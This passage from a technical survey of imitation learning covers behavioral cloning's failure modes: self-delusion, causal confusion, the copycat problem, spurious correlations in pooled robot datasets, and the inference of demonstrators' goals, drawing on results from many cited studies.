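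Swamy and colleagues proved that an agent trained on the expert's answers can match the expert's average reward in the long run if it can eventually identify the hidden fact and recover from its early mistakes. Its long-run shortfall per step is at most its eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from one mistake. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the early ones, and in some problems cloning's actual shortfall is of that order.

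In all three tasks tested by Vuorio and colleagues, agents trained with DAgger quickly approached the performance of the policy that had the missing information. These agents didn't have that information while acting, so its absence alone cannot explain why the clones did so badly. But DAgger also reduces ordinary compounding errors, and the experiment does not measure how much of the gain came from that.

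If different people label different episodes, the labels remove self-delusion about facts but also train the agent to mix the people's styles at every step. This happens because the labels do not depend on whose style the agent followed earlier in the episode. Having one person provide all the labels would avoid the mixing.

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require an expert. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five were random. The experts always knew the full code, so the lock always opened once they finished flipping switches. The model therefore predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

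The researchers then retrained the model on its own games, with failed attempts recorded as failures. By one measure, the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which it found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the model's predictions about its own guesses but could not supply the code. Recording the outcomes matters here. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model that simply learns from its own text will confirm its errors.

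### Learning the hidden fact from exploration

Vuorio and colleagues developed a method that uses recorded demonstrations without querying the expert. The agent first explores the environment using a policy without access to the hidden fact θ. A network called the inference model learns to estimate θ from how the environment responds. Because the exploration policy chose its actions without access to θ, there is no reason for the network to treat those actions as evidence about it.

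The researchers then use this network to estimate θ for each of the expert's recordings, and train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state and the estimate. When the agent acts, it updates the estimate after each response and gives the policy the new estimate.

In the bandit, this method closely matched the interventional policy. It matched DAgger in two of the three other tasks and came close in the third, where the four-legged robot often set off in the wrong direction. DAgger's extra expert labels probably helped the robot recover. The method needs access to the environment and demonstrations that cover enough situations, and in the bandit it took more training than ordinary cloning.

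Vuorio and colleagues also proved that recordings can be enough under much stronger conditions. The hidden fact must stay fixed, there must be infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and each must contain every action in every state infinitely often. One could then measure how the world responds and what the expert does within each recording. Real demonstrations are far from meeting these conditions, especially if the expert never makes certain mistakes.

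### Inverse reinforcement learning and causal knowledge

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and trains the agent to maximize it. During training, the agent acts in the environment and encounters the results of its own actions. Swamy and colleagues proved that such methods can also match the expert in the long run, under conditions similar to those for methods that query the expert.

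This is harder in practice. Vuorio and colleagues tested GAIL, which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's and rewards the agent for behavior that the network classifies as the expert's. On the lunar lander, GAIL did better than cloning but worse than their own method. On the other two tasks it did worse than cloning, even though it received four times as much data per training step as the other methods. It also failed in the bandit, where the expert acts partly at random, because a policy that always makes the same choice can earn the highest reward under GAIL.

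Newer methods have done better when researchers specify the causal relationships. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, added hidden influences such as wind to simulated maze tasks and hid the robot's orientation from the agent. They used a causal diagram to choose which observations the policy should use, then applied two methods based on inverse reinforcement learning. These methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded.

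Even with the right inputs, cloning fell short on long tasks. With the same causal knowledge, a cloned four-legged robot reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one. A cloned humanoid reached only 30.8% in a medium maze, where successful attempts took more than 1,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to compounding errors. Their approach also needs an accurate causal diagram, which may not be available for data from many human operators.

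The expert may not observe a hidden influence either. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate facts that only the expert observes from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator observes. They use the earlier history as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the policy's inputs but is unrelated to the hidden noise. This lets them estimate how the expert responds to the inputs without distortion from the noise. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

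### Demonstrators who have to find out for themselves

An expert who already knows a fact never needs to look for it. The interventional policy can avoid false conclusions, but it only combines actions that such an expert would take. If the expert never looks, the agent will not learn to look, even with more labels from the expert.

One solution is to give the demonstrator no more information than the agent has. The demonstrator's choices then depend only on the shared history, so the factor π(aₖ | sₖ, θ) becomes π(aₖ | hₖ), which is the same for every value of θ and cancels. The conditional and interventional policies become identical, so ordinary cloning avoids self-delusion. The recordings will also contain whatever the demonstrator did to find out the missing fact.

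In one experiment in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play a maze game while seeing only the area around their character, so they had to explore. The recordings given to the agent still showed the whole maze. These demonstrations averaged 51.6 steps, compared with 28.6 for people who saw everything.

Policies trained on restricted and ordinary demonstrators did about equally well on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the policy trained on restricted demonstrators kept improving with further training, while the other got slightly worse. Longer recordings alone don't explain the difference, because a policy trained on over twice as many ordinary demonstrations, with the same total number of steps as the restricted data, still failed to generalize.

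The researchers also had operators insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes with a robot arm. In one experiment, they trained policies on a square and a star and tested them on a plus and an ellipse. The operators saw a clear image, an image with added noise, or an image in which software masked the hole.

| Image shown to the operator | Operator's success | Robot's success with plus | Robot's success with ellipse |
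|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Hiding information helped as long as the operators could still do the task. With very strong noise, they often failed, and the policy did much worse than with moderate noise. Zisselman and colleagues also derived a bound in which the error from moving to new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I measures the task information available to the demonstrator and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. The bound has a separate term for any loss in the demonstrator's performance.

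These experiments do not test self-delusion directly, because the agent saw more than its demonstrators. But they show that people who lack information demonstrate ways of coping without it, which a clone can use in new situations.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) tests the effect of missing information more directly. In it, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer arm. The team compared three ways of collecting demonstrations and ran 30 trials with each resulting policy.

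In the first, the operator stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it at once. The trained robot chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. In the second, the operator saw only what the robot's cameras showed but already knew where the block was. The robot then chose correctly 53% of the time, so limiting the operator to the camera view made little difference while the operator still knew the block's location in advance.

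In the third, the operator first made the robot lean over and look, and chose an arm only after seeing the block. The robot then chose the correct arm in all 30 trials. It completed the whole pick-and-place task 60% of the time, compared with 33% and 40% for the other two policies, and still had some difficulty handling the block.

Searches and pointless detours both make a demonstration longer. The same study found that policies reproduce about 90% of the extra distance from detours, so the team recommends removing detours but keeping movements that gather information. Keeping only the shortest demonstrations would discard the searches too, and the robot could then have to guess which arm to use.

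## Causal confusion about what drove the demonstrator

An agent can misidentify what caused its demonstrators' actions even when it observes everything they acted on. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that correlates with the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. De Haan and colleagues describe two cloned cars. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

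### Why training can favor the brake light

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, including ten stops of 20 steps each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only on the first step of each stop and the first step after it, so it is right on 98% of steps. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 3% of the images is right on 97%, so training favors the policy that follows the light. When the cloned car drives, the light is off at first and only braking turns it on, so the car never brakes.

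In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the previous state and action influence everything in the current image, including the pedestrian's position and the brake light. An arrow leads from the pedestrian to the driver's next action, but none leads there from the light. The previous state and action are a confounder, because a driver who braked a moment ago turned on the light and probably still has a pedestrian ahead. In the example, the driver brakes on 95% of the steps with the light on. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would brake no more often than usual:

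P(brake | light on) = 0.95

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) = 0.20

Testing the policy on held-out recordings does not expose the mistake, because the light is correlated with braking there too. The correlation breaks only when the policy's own actions start to control the light.

Self-delusion comes from missing information, but here the model can see the pedestrian. The 20 steps where the light and the pedestrian predict different actions also show which one the driver responds to. A flexible model should learn to respond to the pedestrian if it has enough such steps, but otherwise it may rely on whichever feature is easier to detect.

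### Experiments with the previous action as an input

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a symbol on the screen.

All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data. As the number of demonstrations grew, policies that were not given the previous action as an input earned rewards close to the expert's, while policies that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out actions better but scored lower when it played.

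The researchers also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Of the two policies, only one received the car's past path as an additional input. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

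The policy with history predicted the recordings better than the one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues interpret this as causal confusion. Wang and colleagues, who ran the comparison, had not given that explanation, and the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### The copycat problem

The most common misleading feature may be the demonstrator's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver sets off, but on the road it would never set off. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

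A clone that learns only from the previous action will set off at a random moment regardless of the light's color, like the robot that opened its gripper at random times. If its actions are sampled at low temperature, it will never set off.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. Two successive camera images, for example, show whether the car was moving. They tested this on six simulated robots, hiding the robots' speeds so that policies needed two successive observations to estimate them. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. Its error was 3 to 39 times as large for the experts as for their clones, so the clones' actions were much more predictable from their earlier ones. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the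 less of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Some cloned running robots never started to move.

Even so, memory led to higher reward than a single observation did in five of the six tasks. The benefit of the information about speed outweighed the harm from copying.

The researchers' remedy keeps the policy's memory but discourages it from simply repeating the previous action. One part of the policy turns observations into features, and another chooses an action from them. During training, an opposing network is trained to predict the previous action from the features, and the policy learns features that make this difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove useful information, since the next action is often similar. The opposing network therefore also receives the expert's current action, so training doesn't push the policy to remove information that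 the current action already provides.

The method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 for a two-legged walker, where the expert earned 2,428. For a humanoid, the reward rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. One version's prediction error on held-out Hopper data was about ten times that of ordinary cloning, but it earned more than twice the reward. The method works only if the designer knows which variable is misleading, and the gains were not significant when policies learned from images.

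*BPP* (2026), which presents a method that gives robot policies selected moments from the past, reports that longer histories still often hurt performance. It also states that policies can come to rely on irrelevant temporal patterns even without a record of past actions. Memory can also have too little influence. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers gave a two-armed robot different histories that led to the same present situation. The robot chose the target its history called for in only 6 of 32 attempts on one task and 8 of 32 on another. Changing the random seed altered its movements about nine times as much as changing its memory did.

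### When the background reveals the demonstrator

With several demonstrators, a feature can be misleading because it shows who is acting. Suppose experts recorded all their cup demonstrations at a white table and novices recorded the same number at a wooden one. Just above the table, novices let go of the cup too early 30% of the time and experts never do. The table is in the image, so it is part of the state, and the state-weighted mixture gives novices all the weight at the wooden table and none at the white one. A robot deployed at a wooden table will therefore let go too early 30% of the time, even though it has also learned how experts set a cup down.

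Demonstrator identity is the confounder here because it determines both the table and how the demonstrator lets go. The brake light sometimes didn't match the driver's action for a step, but these recordings contain no expert at a wooden table. More data of the same kind would only make the robot more certain to act like a novice there. At a table of another color, its behavior would depend on which of the two tables the network treats as more similar to the new one.

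A study of robots that push a T-shaped block shows how readily policies distinguish between data sources. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, combined recordings of a person steering a real robot with simulated recordings from a planning program. With 50 human demonstrations, adding the simulated data raised success on the real robot from 10 to as many as 19 out of 20 attempts.

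The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell real scenes from simulated ones using the policies' internal activity. The classifiers were 100% accurate when given the image features and 74% to 93% accurate when given the last layer before the output, so the policies kept this information almost until they chose an action. One policy's actions mostly resembled the person's on the real robot and the planner's in simulation. The result on the real robot is less surprising than Wei and colleagues suggest, because although the data contained ten times as many planner demonstrations as human ones, training drew on the human ones 75% of the time. The switch in simulation is better evidence that the surroundings determined whom the policy imitated.

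A policy benefits from recognizing the source when each source's actions suit different conditions. In a follow-up with two simulators, making their images look the same lowered success when their physics differed, and giving the policy the simulator's identity restored success. When the physics matched, making the images look the same raised success. The same action is right at both tables, so recognizing the source there only identifies which demonstrator was careless.

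### When pooling creates or breaks a false correlation

Let b be a background cue, a an action and i the demonstrator. The covariance between cue and action in pooled data is

Cov(b, a) = E[Cov(b, a | i)] + Cov(E[b | i], E[a | i])

The term E[Cov(b, a | i)] averages the covariances within each demonstrator's recordings. Pooling can shrink this term. For example, if one person always puts a bowl to the left of the cup and another always puts it to the right, the bowl becomes a poor guide to where to reach. The term Cov(E[b | i], E[a | i]) is the covariance between the demonstrators' averages, so pooling creates a new correlation if demonstrators differ in both the cue and the action.

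In the table example, background and early release are not correlated within either group, because each group has only one background. If b = 1 stands for the wooden table and a = 1 for an early release, the pooled covariance is 1 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, all of which comes from the difference between the groups.

If each group recorded half its demonstrations at each table, the covariance would be zero, and the robot would let go early 15% of the time at both tables. The background would no longer affect which group the robot imitates, but the robot would still sometimes imitate the novices. A robot that will only ever work at the white table would do better with the spurious correlation left in place.

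Large robot datasets have the structure that creates such correlations. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analyzed Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from separate projects. Recordings within each project look alike and differ visibly from those of other projects. When the researchers told three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that only one other project had recorded.

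For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues measure how strongly the viewpoint predicts the task with

2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here u is the task, v is the viewpoint, I(u, v) is the information they share, and C is the total entropy of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The shared information is one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still identifies which dataset an image came from. More variety within each dataset therefore makes the viewpoint a less complete guide to the task, but it doesn't remove the shortcut.

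Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit for datasets that overlap, which falls to zero once both contain the same tasks and viewpoints. This cannot hold in general, because proportions matter too. Suppose that in one dataset 90% of the images show task A and, independently, 90% come from the left camera, while in the other 90% show task B and, independently, 90% come from the right camera. After pooling, 82% of the left-camera images still show task A.

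Their experiments show that variety helps when it weakens the link between viewpoint and task. They trained π0, a robot model that follows written instructions, on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often handled the wrong object. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the mix-ups. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint, without new demonstrations, raised success from 20% to 55%. In a simulated test with another model, going from 2 viewpoints to 10 reduced success on new combinations to zero, because each task had its own viewpoint.

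These tests support the prediction about novices only indirectly, because the background predicted the task rather than the demonstrator's skill. A bookshelf experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) is closer, because the background was correlated with the strategy used. A robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both strategies were equally common in the data, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background, and a policy tested against that background could pull horizontally when it should have pulled vertically. One method for selecting demonstrations wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book. Another identified horizontal pulls against white as the cause, and rebalancing the data accordingly brought success to 84%.

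### Testing possible causes by intervention

When better data are not available, researchers can try to identify which features to ignore. If an image contains n separate features and each may or may not influence the demonstrator, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to cover all of them by hiding a random subset of the features at each training step and giving the network an input that indicated which ones remained.

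They then looked for the right subset of features in two ways. In the first, they let policies with different subsets act and asked the expert about the states where the policies disagreed most. In the second, they ran the policies and compared their total rewards. Both times, they fitted one weight to each feature instead of testing every subset. In Pong, this meant estimating 30 weights instead of comparing about a billion subsets.

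On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked on these two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On Pong and UpNDown, running the policies raised rewards to the level of a comparable policy that never saw the previous action. Asking the expert did not help on the Atari games.

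The search depends on separating the image into meaningful features. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's features, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. In Wen and colleagues' version of Hopper, where the misleading information was spread across many inputs, the method earned 145, about half as much as ordinary cloning with a memory. Choosing features by reward can also move the agent away from its demonstrators, because it favors the features that earn the most reward, even if no demonstrator used them.

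### Changing the initial state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, randomize the state in which each demonstration starts, without querying the expert or using rewards. Because nothing has happened yet, a brake light or similar indicator should not correlate with the rest of the scene.

The researchers' program keeps a feature only if some part of the true state, such as the angle of a pole, is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to one of the expert's next few actions. It hides all other features. They proved that, with unlimited demonstrations, the program almost never hides a feature the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a fixed number of steps and uses only features that reflect the true state.

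In a simulated pole-balancing task with an added indicator of the previous action, the resulting policy did about as well as one whose indicator the researchers had covered by hand. With a simulated two-jointed arm, it clearly beat ordinary cloning but did worse than a policy with the indicator covered, probably because the program had not separated the features cleanly. The method also requires measurements of the true state and control over how each demonstration starts, which are rarely available with existing pooled recordings.

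### Gaze and markers

Demonstrators can also show what they are paying attention to. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games, then penalized the network during training when its activity was concentrated away from where the person had looked. The agent does not need an eye tracker once it is trained.

Training with gaze raised scores by 13% on average over ordinary cloning, and by 27% when the screen also showed the previous action. In the game DemonAttack, showing the previous action cut the cloned policy's score from 734 to 263, and training with gaze raised it only to 437. In a driving simulator, the method improved scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% in new conditions.

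In two games, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only 20% of the demonstrations, which reduces how much gaze data has to be recorded. But people sometimes look at irrelevant things, and tracking their eyes is harder outside a laboratory. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method does not address the copycat problem, since looking at the right object does not stop a policy from repeating its last action.

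Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let people point out the relevant objects directly. They give the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl's position b is always 10 cm to the left of the cup's position c, then c = b + 10, and every rule of the form

reach for w c + (1 − w)(b + 10)

fits the demonstrations perfectly, whatever the value of w. More demonstrations with the same arrangement cannot determine w. If someone later moves the bowl by 20 cm, a robot with w = 0.5 misses the cup by 10 cm.

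In this method, the demonstrator sticks small markers on the important objects and names them aloud. Software blacks out the rest of the image, and the policy learns from what remains. Another network then learns to extract the same features from full images, so the robot can work without markers or spoken hints.

In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once with ordinary demonstrations. The markers and speech took extra time, so participants gave about 9 demonstrations instead of 11. The researchers trained each policy on about seven minutes of the participants' combined data. The policy trained with markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary cloning. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so complete beginners might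 find it harder to choose what to mark.

Both approaches assume that people attend to what matters for the task, and neither directly separates good demonstrators from bad ones. A novice and an expert may both look at the cup and put a marker on it. That could stop the robot from reacting to the color of the table, but it would not show which person's way of releasing the cup the robot should copy.

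## What cloning reveals about demonstrators' goals

Suppose one driver wants to arrive quickly and another wants to avoid accidents. On an empty, straight road both may drive at the speed limit, so their recordings look the same. When the careful driver slows before a bend, the recording is also consistent with wanting to save fuel or keep a passenger from feeling sick. The cloning loss depends only on the recorded actions, so it is the same whichever goal produced them. If two goals lead to the same actions in every recorded state, no amount of such data can show which one the driver had.

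### Acting as if one had a goal

A clone can act as if it had a driver's goal without representing that goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behavior consistent with a goal in a given setting if it serves that goal well there. If a cloned car slows down before every bend, its behavior can be consistent with avoiding accidents, saving fuel and many other goals at once, and the car need not represent any of them.

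An agent that represents a goal has an internal stand-in for the outcome that helps select its actions. Psychologists test for this by changing the outcome. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. Researchers then move the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps running there, they call the behavior a habit. A clone trained only on recordings from before the move would probably keep running to the old place, even if every rat in the data had a goal.

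Behavioral tests of an agent's goals leave room for interpretation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behavior fits goals specified in more or less detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Researchers can still create situations in which two candidate goals call for different actions and see which goal the agent's behavior fits.

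### Pooling a fast driver and a careful driver

A clone of several demonstrators may serve no goal well, even if each demonstrator has a clear one. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues study experts who weigh the same objectives differently, such as speed and safety. They assume that each expert's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They prove that, even with unlimited data, cloning the experts' pooled data can produce a policy that another policy beats on every objective.

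Their example has a single state and three actions. In terms of driving, the rewards per step are:

| Action | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 1 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 0 | 1 |
| Drive moderately | 5/6 | 5/6 |

One expert always drives fast, the other always drives carefully, and neither ever drives moderately. With equal amounts of data, the clone picks fast or careful driving at random and earns an average of 1/2 per step on each objective. Moderate driving would earn 1/3 more on both. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − γ), so the total gap is

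1 / (3(1 − γ))

For γ = 0.99, the highest possible total on each objective is 100. The clone earns 50 on both, and moderate driving earns 83 on both.

The clone still earns the average of its demonstrators' returns, whether or not it has a memory. But when two demonstrators are each efficient but sit at opposite extremes, that average can be inefficient.

No cloning method could learn moderate driving from these recordings, since nobody demonstrated it. Separating the data by expert would at least recover the two experts' policies, and the user could then choose between them. No other policy beats either expert on both speed and safety. If the user trades speed against safety at any fixed rate, the better expert at that rate is at least as good as the pooled clone.

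### Sharing data where experts agree

Training a policy for each expert only on that expert's recordings wastes data where experts act alike. Fast and careful drivers, for example, both stop at red lights. MA-BC, an algorithm by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, finds every state in which two experts' recordings contain different actions. It pools the data from all other states, then trains one policy for each expert on that expert's own recordings plus the pooled data.

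The researchers justify this with a result about efficient policies. A chain of Pareto-optimal policies always connects two neighboring points on the Pareto frontier (the set of returns that no policy can improve on for every objective), and each policy in the chain differs from the next in only one state. Efficient policies can therefore be very similar, although two experts at opposite ends of the frontier may disagree in many states.

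Let X be the number of states and K the number in which the experts disagree. To bring a policy within ε of the frontier, separate training needs an amount of data from each expert proportional to

X / ((1 − γ)² ε)

With MA-BC, the amount of data each expert must supply scales with K, the number of states where the experts disagree, instead of X, the total number of states. The experts' pooled data must also reach a total proportional to C X / ((1 − γ)² ε). If there are 1,000 states and the experts disagree in 20, each expert can supply 50 times less data, as long as the pooled total is large enough.

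The factor C depends on how much the experts' paths overlap, and is 1 if they all visit the same states equally often. If only one expert ever visits some state, the other experts' data cannot help there, and C can become so large that pooling has no benefit. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method that learns separate policies from recordings alone can avoid this dependence on K and C.

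MA-BC was tested on three simulated tasks with discrete states. In one, a submarine chooses between nearby treasures of low value and distant ones of high value. In all three, ordinary cloning on the pooled data did not approach the frontier, however much data it received. Separate training and MA-BC both did, and MA-BC needed less data. In the submarine task, the pooled policy chose at random wherever the experts disagreed, while the closest efficient policy made a random choice in only one state, between two neighboring treasures.

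MA-BC shares an action between experts until a recording contradicts it, so it can make mistakes when data are scarce. With five recordings from each expert, the policy for the submarine expert who wanted to save time used other experts' actions in four states where those actions led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 recordings from each, that expert had visited more states, and the new data corrected three of the four mistakes.

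With continuous states, two experts almost never visit exactly the same state, so the algorithm has to compare similar ones. In a simulated drone task, one expert flew fast and the other saved energy. To imitate one of them, the algorithm also used a recording from the other if its state was close to one of the target expert's states and the two actions differed by no more than the target expert's own actions could over that distance. A loose definition of "close" helped when data were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. This version has no guarantee, and the researchers calculated the permitted difference from the experts' true control rules, which they would not know for a human pilot.

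The main algorithm requires a label showing which expert produced each recording. A variant works without these labels by assuming that each recording shows only one expert. If a driver speeds up at a yellow light and later overtakes a truck in the same recording, the variant assigns both actions to the same expert. With three or more experts, the variant also requires that no two of them choose the same action in any state where the group disagrees.

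Both versions assume that experts always act on their goals, and the variant is especially sensitive to lapses. If the careful driver overtakes the truck just once, that recording connects the two drivers' actions and the variant can no longer separate them.

### Inferring several goals

MA-BC produces a policy for each expert but does not identify what the expert wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to do this by finding a reward that explains the behavior. A single reward for the pooled drivers would be misleading, because it would describe one person who likes fast driving and careful driving equally and strongly dislikes anything in between.

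Methods for several intentions instead sort the demonstrations into groups while fitting a reward to each group. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) states the usual assumption, which is that each demonstration comes from a noisily optimal policy for one of K rewards. Noisily optimal means that better actions are more likely:

πₖ(a | s) ∝ exp(Qₖ(s, a))

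Here Qₖ(s, a) is the total future reward, under reward k, that follows from taking action a in state s.

The standard procedure, expectation–maximization, alternates between two steps until the groups settle. The first uses the current rewards and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group, much as a policy with memory infers its demonstrator from the actions so far. The second refits each group's reward, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that group.

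Suppose that, under the current rewards, hurried drivers overtake 80% of the time and careful drivers 20%, and that the two groups are equally large. A recording in which the driver overtakes at four of five opportunities then has a 98% probability of coming from the hurried group. At three of five, the probability is 80%, so the recording influences both groups' rewards.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) credits this approach to Babes and colleagues in 2011. It also describes a later study that used the method to group students by their behavior, and notes that most such methods cannot handle large continuous state spaces. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) represents the rewards with a neural network that has some parts shared by all groups. It also estimates the number of groups by letting a demonstration start a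 new group if it fits none of the existing ones well.

Demonstrators may share a main goal and differ only in their preferences about how to reach it. Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, describe an earlier method that writes demonstrator i's reward as

rᵢ(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + eᵢ(s, a)

and penalizes large values of the personal part eᵢ. Whatever the demonstrators have in common then tends to end up in r₀. For the two drivers, r₀ might reward reaching the destination, while the personal parts reward speed or caution.

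Sreeramdass and colleagues use a similar division to generate new variations of a task, such as running at speeds that nobody demonstrated. On three simulated tasks, their method reproduced the intended variations with about 21% less error than earlier methods. The researchers assume that every demonstration performs the task optimally. For the cup recordings, this assumption would imply that a novice who released a cup too early preferred to drop it.

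### Telling goals from mistakes

The difficulty is more general than any one method. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer can see only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and for every possible reward there is some planner that produces it. Careful driving, for example, has at least these explanations:

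| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid accidents | Chooses good actions |
| To cause accidents | Always chooses the worst action for this aim |
| Nothing | Drives this way whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the actions recorded | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

All four predict the same recordings. More recordings would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, as an ideal clone would. Watching the driver in other environments can separate some goals, such as saving fuel and avoiding accidents, but it cannot rule out a driver who wants accidents and always plans badly, since that driver would look careful in every environment.

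Simplicity does not single out the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can hardly be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The explanation that the driver wants nothing needs little more than that program, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the explanation that the driver wants accidents, also adds very little to the program's length.

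The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it must specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on using a programming language that can express operations such as reversing a reward in little code, as most ordinary languages can.

Researchers usually respond by adding an assumption about how people plan. Under noisy optimality, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so frequent actions reveal preferences. This assumption works poorly when mistakes are systematic. In the earlier example, novices let go of a tipped cup 70% of the time and straightened it 30% of the time. Noisy optimality would imply that they valued letting go more, by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 units of reward.

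Other researchers model particular biases. Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Another method starts with a noisily optimal planner and adjusts it to fit a person who errs systematically.

Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful about such approaches but argue that some assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions, must come from outside the data. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

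A natural assumption about pooled demonstrations is that all the demonstrators want the same result. If so, the expert's actions show what the novice was trying to do, and releasing a cup too early counts as a mistake. This is plausible for people setting down cups, but it would be wrong for the two drivers because it would treat one driver's preference as a mistake.

### An agent that follows the wrong partner

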